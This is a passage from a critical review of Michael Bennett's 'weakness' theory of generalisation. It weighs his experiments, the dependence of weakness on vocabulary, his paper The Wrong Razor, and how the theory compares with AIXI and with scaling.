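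Bennett says the weakest model generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. The factor of 5 comes from multiplication with six examples, where the rates were .05 and .01. The interval widths imply roughly 12 successes against 2 in about 250 trials, so a few different outcomes would have changed the ratio greatly. In the four settings with more examples, the ratio is between 2 and about 2.8.

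He also reports the average share of the 16 correct strings that each model permitted. The weakest models scored between .74 and .98, and the shortest between .48 and .93. This measure favours weak models because it ignores any wrong strings that a model also permits, so a rule that permitted every string would get a perfect score.

The same figures do help explain why the shortest models did badly. For addition with six examples, they permitted 48% of the correct strings, or about 7.7 of the 16. Six of those were the examples, so the shortest model typically added fewer than two of the ten correct strings it had not seen. The weakest model added about six. Every situation in these tasks has a correct answer, so by the necessity argument, a model that permits fewer than 16 strings is certain to fail. Part of the advantage of weak models probably comes from avoiding rules too strict to answer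 every case.

The result also depends on which rules the program could choose from. Bennett describes them as all the expressions about the eight bits that one can write in propositional logic, using "not", "and" and "or", but for addition the program must have searched a narrower set. Among all such expressions, the weakest valid rule permits every string that the examples don't show to be wrong. In each unseen situation it would permit both values of the missing bit, so it would never generalise exactly. Choosing the weakest rule did well, but that depended on excluding this useless rule from the search.

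The experiment's tasks, addition and multiplication, are also far from the theorem's assumptions. They follow regular patterns, whereas almost all tasks in a uniform distribution do not. So the experiment gives some evidence that weakness is a useful guide on regular problems with a suitable vocabulary, but it cannot confirm a theorem about random tasks.

### Later evidence

Bennett's later works rely on the same trials. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* cites the 110–500% range, and the thesis reprints the arithmetic results without adding a larger test. Bennett and colleagues refer readers to supporting experiments on GitHub. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025), a two-page conference summary of the thesis, still describes the theory as supported by proofs and experiments.

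Bennett also cites DeepMind's Apperception Engine, whose rules apply to all objects of a kind instead of to particular ones. He argues that this makes the rules weak and explains why they generalise well. But the engine's specialised language may account for some of that success, and he does not measure the weakness of its rules or compare them with stronger rules that fit the same data. He suggests that training neural networks to maximise weakness might improve their generalisation too, but leaves the method for future research.

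## Does the definition escape AIXI's faults, and how has it been received?

Unlike AIXI, Bennett's definition is computable, but it only partly escapes AIXI's other fault, which is that its behaviour depends on somebody's choice of universal machine. In Bennett's theory, which model is weakest similarly depends on the vocabulary. Bennett replies that a vocabulary is an agent's body, so it is not an arbitrary choice. Few independent responses to the theory have been published.

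### How the two agents differ

| | AIXI | Bennett's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it models | Its environment | A task |
| What it prefers | Environments with short programs | Models that permit many decisions |
| How many hypotheses it acts on | All that fit its history, weighted | One of the weakest |
| What counts as success | High total reward | A decision that is "good enough" |
| What it chooses | An action each turn, after looking ahead | A single decision |
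| Where its evidence comes from | Its own actions | Examples that somebody gives it |
| Computable? | No | Yes, given a finite vocabulary and its possible statements |

In the fourth version of the 2022 paper, Bennett writes weakness in a form that mirrors AIXI's weights, and calls the result a computable universal prior:

$$p(m) = \frac{2^{w(m)}}{2^{|L|}}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of statements in the language. AIXI halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of program, while this formula doubles a model's value for every extra statement the model permits. Bennett means each value as one model's chance of suiting a random task, not as a share of a prior in AIXI's sense. AIXI divides a fixed amount of belief among rival environments, so its weights add up to at most 1. Bennett's values add up to more than 1, because the empty statement alone gets 1 and every other model also gets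 a positive value.

AIXI considers every environment that fits its history when choosing its next action, whereas Bennett's agent commits to one model. In the four-bit example, the copying rule tied with {d, j}. An agent that kept both could notice that they disagree about the next decision, but Bennett's agent has to pick one.

How the agent gets its evidence matters more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as implicitly balancing exploration against reward, because it plans with uncertain beliefs about its environment. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior upsets that balance, because AIXI then avoids the actions that would prove the prior wrong. Bennett's agent can't be deterred in this way, because it receives its examples before it chooses a model. Its problem is therefore closer to pure prediction, where a change of machine does limited damage to AIXI's method too. Bennett notes that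 an agent could collect its own examples through repeated attempts, as a reinforcement learner does, but his definition contains no rule for choosing what to try.

Bennett's experiments compare weakness with description length, the number of tests in a model. He chose description length because it is the dominant way to judge how plausible a model is from its description alone. The experiments don't compare weakness with AIXI or Kolmogorov complexity, since both are uncomputable, and they don't include any of the working approximations of AIXI. Description length is a crude substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a model with a hundred tests that a short loop could list has a low Kolmogorov complexity but a description length of 100. The results therefore count against one simple form of the preference for short models, and only indirectly against AIXI.

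### Weakness depends on what the agent can tell apart

Bennett argues that weakness is free of AIXI's subjectivity because it involves neither Kolmogorov complexity nor a universal machine. But weakness is a count, and what it counts depends on the vocabulary.

A small example, which is not Bennett's, shows the effect. An agent knows that case 0 is correct, and cases 1, 2 and 3 belong to situations it hasn't met. Model $p$ permits cases 0 and 1. Model $q$ permits cases 0, 2 and 3, so it is weaker and the agent picks it. Suppose the agent gains two sensors, possibly irrelevant to the task, that can each be on or off in case 1 and are always off otherwise. The agent can now tell four versions of case 1 apart, so $p$ permits five cases while $q$ still permits three, and the agent picks $p$.

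The same trick works on any two models that each permit some case the other forbids. In the four-bit world, a sensor that split the state 1011 in two would break the tie by making {d, j} the only weakest model, and the agent would learn the wrong rule.

The trick fails when one model permits everything that another permits and more, because the more permissive model is then at least as weak in every vocabulary that can express both. Bennett similarly observes that if one test is true wherever another is, a model consisting of the single broader test is at least as weak as one consisting of the narrower test. So part of the ranking is independent of the vocabulary, but the order of many pairs of models can still change with it.

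Bennett lists the vocabulary among the limitations of his theory, but for a different reason. He compares two descriptions of a computer's memory, "address 109 contains 1 and address 110 contains 0" and "some address $i$ contains 1, the next contains 0, and $i$ is 109". They mean the same, but dropping "$i$ is 109" from the second leaves a pattern that can apply anywhere in memory. An agent whose vocabulary has such general parts can build weaker rules. Bennett therefore says that an agent that picks the weakest rules meets his definition of AGI "to the extent possible" given its vocabulary. Bennett thereby admits that a poor vocabulary limits how weak a rule can be, but not that irrelevant tests can reverse the order of two rules.

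Bennett's proposed remedy, strict optimality, requires that no test in a vocabulary be true in only some of the states where another test is true. But in his own four-bit world, test b is true exactly when bit 2 is 1, and test l is true in those states and two others. A designer who wants weak rules would therefore keep l and drop b. No combination of the remaining tests picks out exactly the states where bit 2 is 1. The agent could then no longer express the situations {a, b} and {e, b}, which are the ones it is supposed to learn from.

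### Is the vocabulary a body or an interpreter?

Bennett answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the vocabulary is part of the agent's body. In his paper on computational dualism, he argues that placing cognition within the environment makes objective claims about intelligence possible. On this view, an agent with two extra sensors is a different agent, so it is unsurprising that it learns different things.

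The reply shows that there can be a fact about which model is weakest for a given body, but not that this model is the most likely to be right. The extra sensors in the example changed the agent's choice without providing any evidence about the task. Defenders of AIXI could also make the same reply. Any approximation of AIXI that somebody builds runs on a particular computer in a particular language, so its reference machine is also a physical fact.

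Bennett's own terms have also moved closer to the objection. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett says that a vocabulary defines an "abstraction layer", which he describes as "a general formalisation of any interpreter". He then asks what would remain if there were no abstraction layer, so that every possible test on the world was available. The four-bit world has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible tests. For any rule, one of them is true in exactly the states that the rule permits, so a single test can express it. All rules can then have length 1, and preferring the shortest gives no guidance. This is the sense in which Bennett calls complexity an illusion. (The argument works if weakness counts only complete statements.)

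Weakness depends less on the choice of vocabulary than length does. If every test is available, a rule's weakness is the number of states it permits, and no further choice of vocabulary can change that number. Ranking rules by weakness still requires a world with finitely many states and a fact about where one state ends and the next begins. Bennett assumes that states are irreducible. An agent with a finite body also can't carry out every test, so it has to use the ranking that its own vocabulary supplies.

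In the same paper, Bennett argues that short models often generalise in practice because engineers and natural selection favour vocabularies in which widely useful rules are both weak and short. Shortness then correlates with generalisation without causing it. He compares this to the correlation between leaving by ambulance and dying, which arises because serious injuries lead to both. If he is right, a preference for short models works when the vocabulary has already been shaped to suit the tasks. The sensor example suggests that a preference for weak models also depends on such a vocabulary.

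In his 2025 survey, Bennett says that improving an agent's hardware, and with it the vocabulary, requires searching an infinite space of possible bodies by trial and error or by selection.

### *The Wrong Razor*

Bennett returned to the comparison with AIXI in *The Wrong Razor* (2026). He argues that Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, has no definite content until somebody chooses a code for writing the explanations down. On any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each hypothesis some weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code.

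A standard construction from information theory shows why. Give each hypothesis $h$ a codeword whose length in bits is

$$\ell(h) = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{1}{p(h)} \right\rceil$$

where $p(h)$ is its prior probability and the brackets mean rounding up. Codewords of these lengths always exist such that none is the beginning of another. Because rounding up adds less than one bit, the simplicity weight $2^{-\ell(h)}$ is more than half of $p(h)$ and never exceeds it.

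In the earlier example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, suppose somebody gives a probability of 0.9 to the long formula that predicts 58 and 0.1 to the rule $2k$. A code can write the long formula as 0 and the rule as 1000. Their simplicity weights are then 1/2 and 1/16, so the long formula is the "simpler" hypothesis.

Supporters of AIXI usually answer that universal machines agree on program length up to a constant and that some machines are more natural than others. In the April version of *The Wrong Razor*, Bennett replies that the ranking of agents that act still depends on the machine, as Leike and Hutter also concluded. The coding argument is an easier route to part of that conclusion. But it does not show that the codes people use are as perverse as the one above, and a universal machine can favour only a limited number of strange hypotheses before the translation constant becomes very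 large.

Bennett instead prefers the weakest correct description, a principle he calls Bennett's razor. According to the paper, this choice is Bayes optimal (best on average given the agent's prior beliefs) when unseen requirements are "exchangeable", meaning that the probability of a set of them depends only on the set's size.

Bennett's original formula holds if every set of unseen requirements is equally likely and a policy only has to permit everything required. A policy that permits $b$ of $u$ unseen outcomes then succeeds with probability $2^{b-u}$. As before, this gives the weaker policy no advantage when the agent also has to rule out wrong decisions.

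Exchangeability depends on the vocabulary too. In the earlier example, with three unseen cases, $p$ succeeds with probability 1/4 and $q$ with probability 1/2. After the two sensors split case 1, there are six unseen cases, and the probability stays at 1/4 for $p$ but falls to 1/16 for $q$. Treating the three original cases as exchangeable is a different assumption from treating the six finer ones that way, and we would need to know the task to tell which is better.

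For continuous settings, *The Wrong Razor* introduces μ-weakness, which does not change when somebody relabels the space of possibilities. In mathematics, μ usually stands for a measure, a way of assigning sizes to sets. A measure could repair the example by giving the four versions of case 1 a combined size of 1, which would make $q$ weaker again. But somebody would have to choose those sizes, much as a user of AIXI has to choose a machine.

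The paper also connects weakness to regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible result. The minimum average regret of an agent with a fixed internal representation $M$ equals the "forgetting cost", $K_\rho(M)$. Under a particular prior that treats requirements as independent, the best policy that uses $M$ generalises with probability $e^{-K_\rho(M)}$, which is 1 when the forgetting cost is 0 and about 14% when it is 2. This brings the theory closer to AIXI's subject, because regret measures degrees of success, whereas decisions under the 2022 definition are only correct or incorrect.

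Bennett names two ideal agents to replace AIXI. BAGI maximises weakness with a fixed body, and UNAGI does so across bodies. This distinction resembles the one he drew in 2022 between an AGI and a superintelligence.

### Publication and independent responses

In his 2025 thesis, Bennett writes that the 2022 paper had spent three years under review at *IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computational Intelligence*. He instead published its key result through the annual conference on Artificial General Intelligence, starting with his paper on weak and short hypotheses in Stockholm in 2023.

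Bennett won the best student paper award at that conference for a different paper, "Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness", which applies the theory to cause and effect. MINT's *Michael Bennett Wins AGI Best Student Paper (Again)* reports that he won for the second year running, but does not name the 2022 paper. The Data Skeptic podcast episode *Computable AGI* presented his work on formal definitions of AGI to a wider audience.

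His paper on computational dualism won an award at the 2024 conference in Seattle, where he also published *Is Complexity an Illusion?* In 2025 he published *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy*, which acknowledges "flaws in its formal presentation, which undermine the optimality claims" and offers new proofs. He also co-edited that year's proceedings. The AGI conference community has clearly welcomed his work, but awards for applying the theory are not evidence that its central theorem is correct.

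Most of the work that builds on weakness is Bennett's own. By 2025 he had written 21 papers, many using the same framework to discuss language, consciousness or the origins of life. In his thesis, he lists Marcus Hutter and the AGI researcher Samuel Allen Alexander among his 13 advisers and thanks Elija Perrier for encouragement or feedback. Their involvement does not imply that any of them accepts the theory.

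The thesis passed without corrections. One anonymous examiner called it "a foundational advance in the conceptual and mathematical understanding of inductive bias", a learner's tendency to prefer some models over others. Bennett chose which of the examiners' comments to quote, and in those excerpts they praise the thesis as a whole without examining how the proof counts tasks.

The most detailed independent critique comes from Simmons, who calls the theory's direction exciting. He wants the theory to cover ordinary classifiers, such as one that labels anything with wheels a car unless there are train tracks in the picture. Simmons suggests that a policy could be a set of statements, one for each class, instead of a single statement, and notes that Bennett's definition of inference would hardly need to change.

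This would solve the problem of the red and blue boxes if outputs were complete statements, but it would make the preference for weakness useless. A policy could then combine the known correct decisions with every statement outside the situations already seen. It would fit the examples perfectly and be weaker than any other policy that fits them, yet it would permit every decision in a new situation. Some of the benefit that Bennett attributes to weakness therefore comes from his restriction to single statements.

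Researchers show little sign of having adopted weakness as a replacement for AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* still presents AIXI as the upper bound on universal intelligence. It identifies the main obstacle as the incomputability of both AIXI and the matching intelligence measure.

### Weakness and scale

In 2022, Bennett hoped his approach would make AGI more accessible, because only large organisations can afford to train models that need a lot of data. He gave no version of the method that works at scale.

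By the time of his 2025 survey, Bennett had made weakness one of three general strategies for building intelligent systems. "Scale-maxing" means increasing computing power, data and model size, "simp-maxing" means choosing simple models, and "w-maxing" means choosing weak ones. W-maxing now also includes delegating control to lower levels of a system, as living bodies do when their cells and organs adapt locally.

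In the survey, he also changed his working definition of AGI to a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system has to plan experiments and balance exploring against using what it already knows. The weakest-model rule does not provide those abilities, so Bennett expects an AGI to combine several tools and strategies. He mentions architectures such as Hyperon and NARS, which mix or extend symbolic reasoning methods, as promising candidates.

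Bennett concedes in the survey that scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He argues that returns are diminishing and that large models such as GPT-4 struggle with novelty and "always will", because novel things are by definition those with few examples. By late 2026, however, AI systems built on large models had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Bennett could credit some of that success to search and structured reasoning, since he already classed OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid rather than a product of scale alone. But the results are strong evidence against his prediction that such systems would remain poor at anything new. His criticism of how much data and energy they need could still be right.
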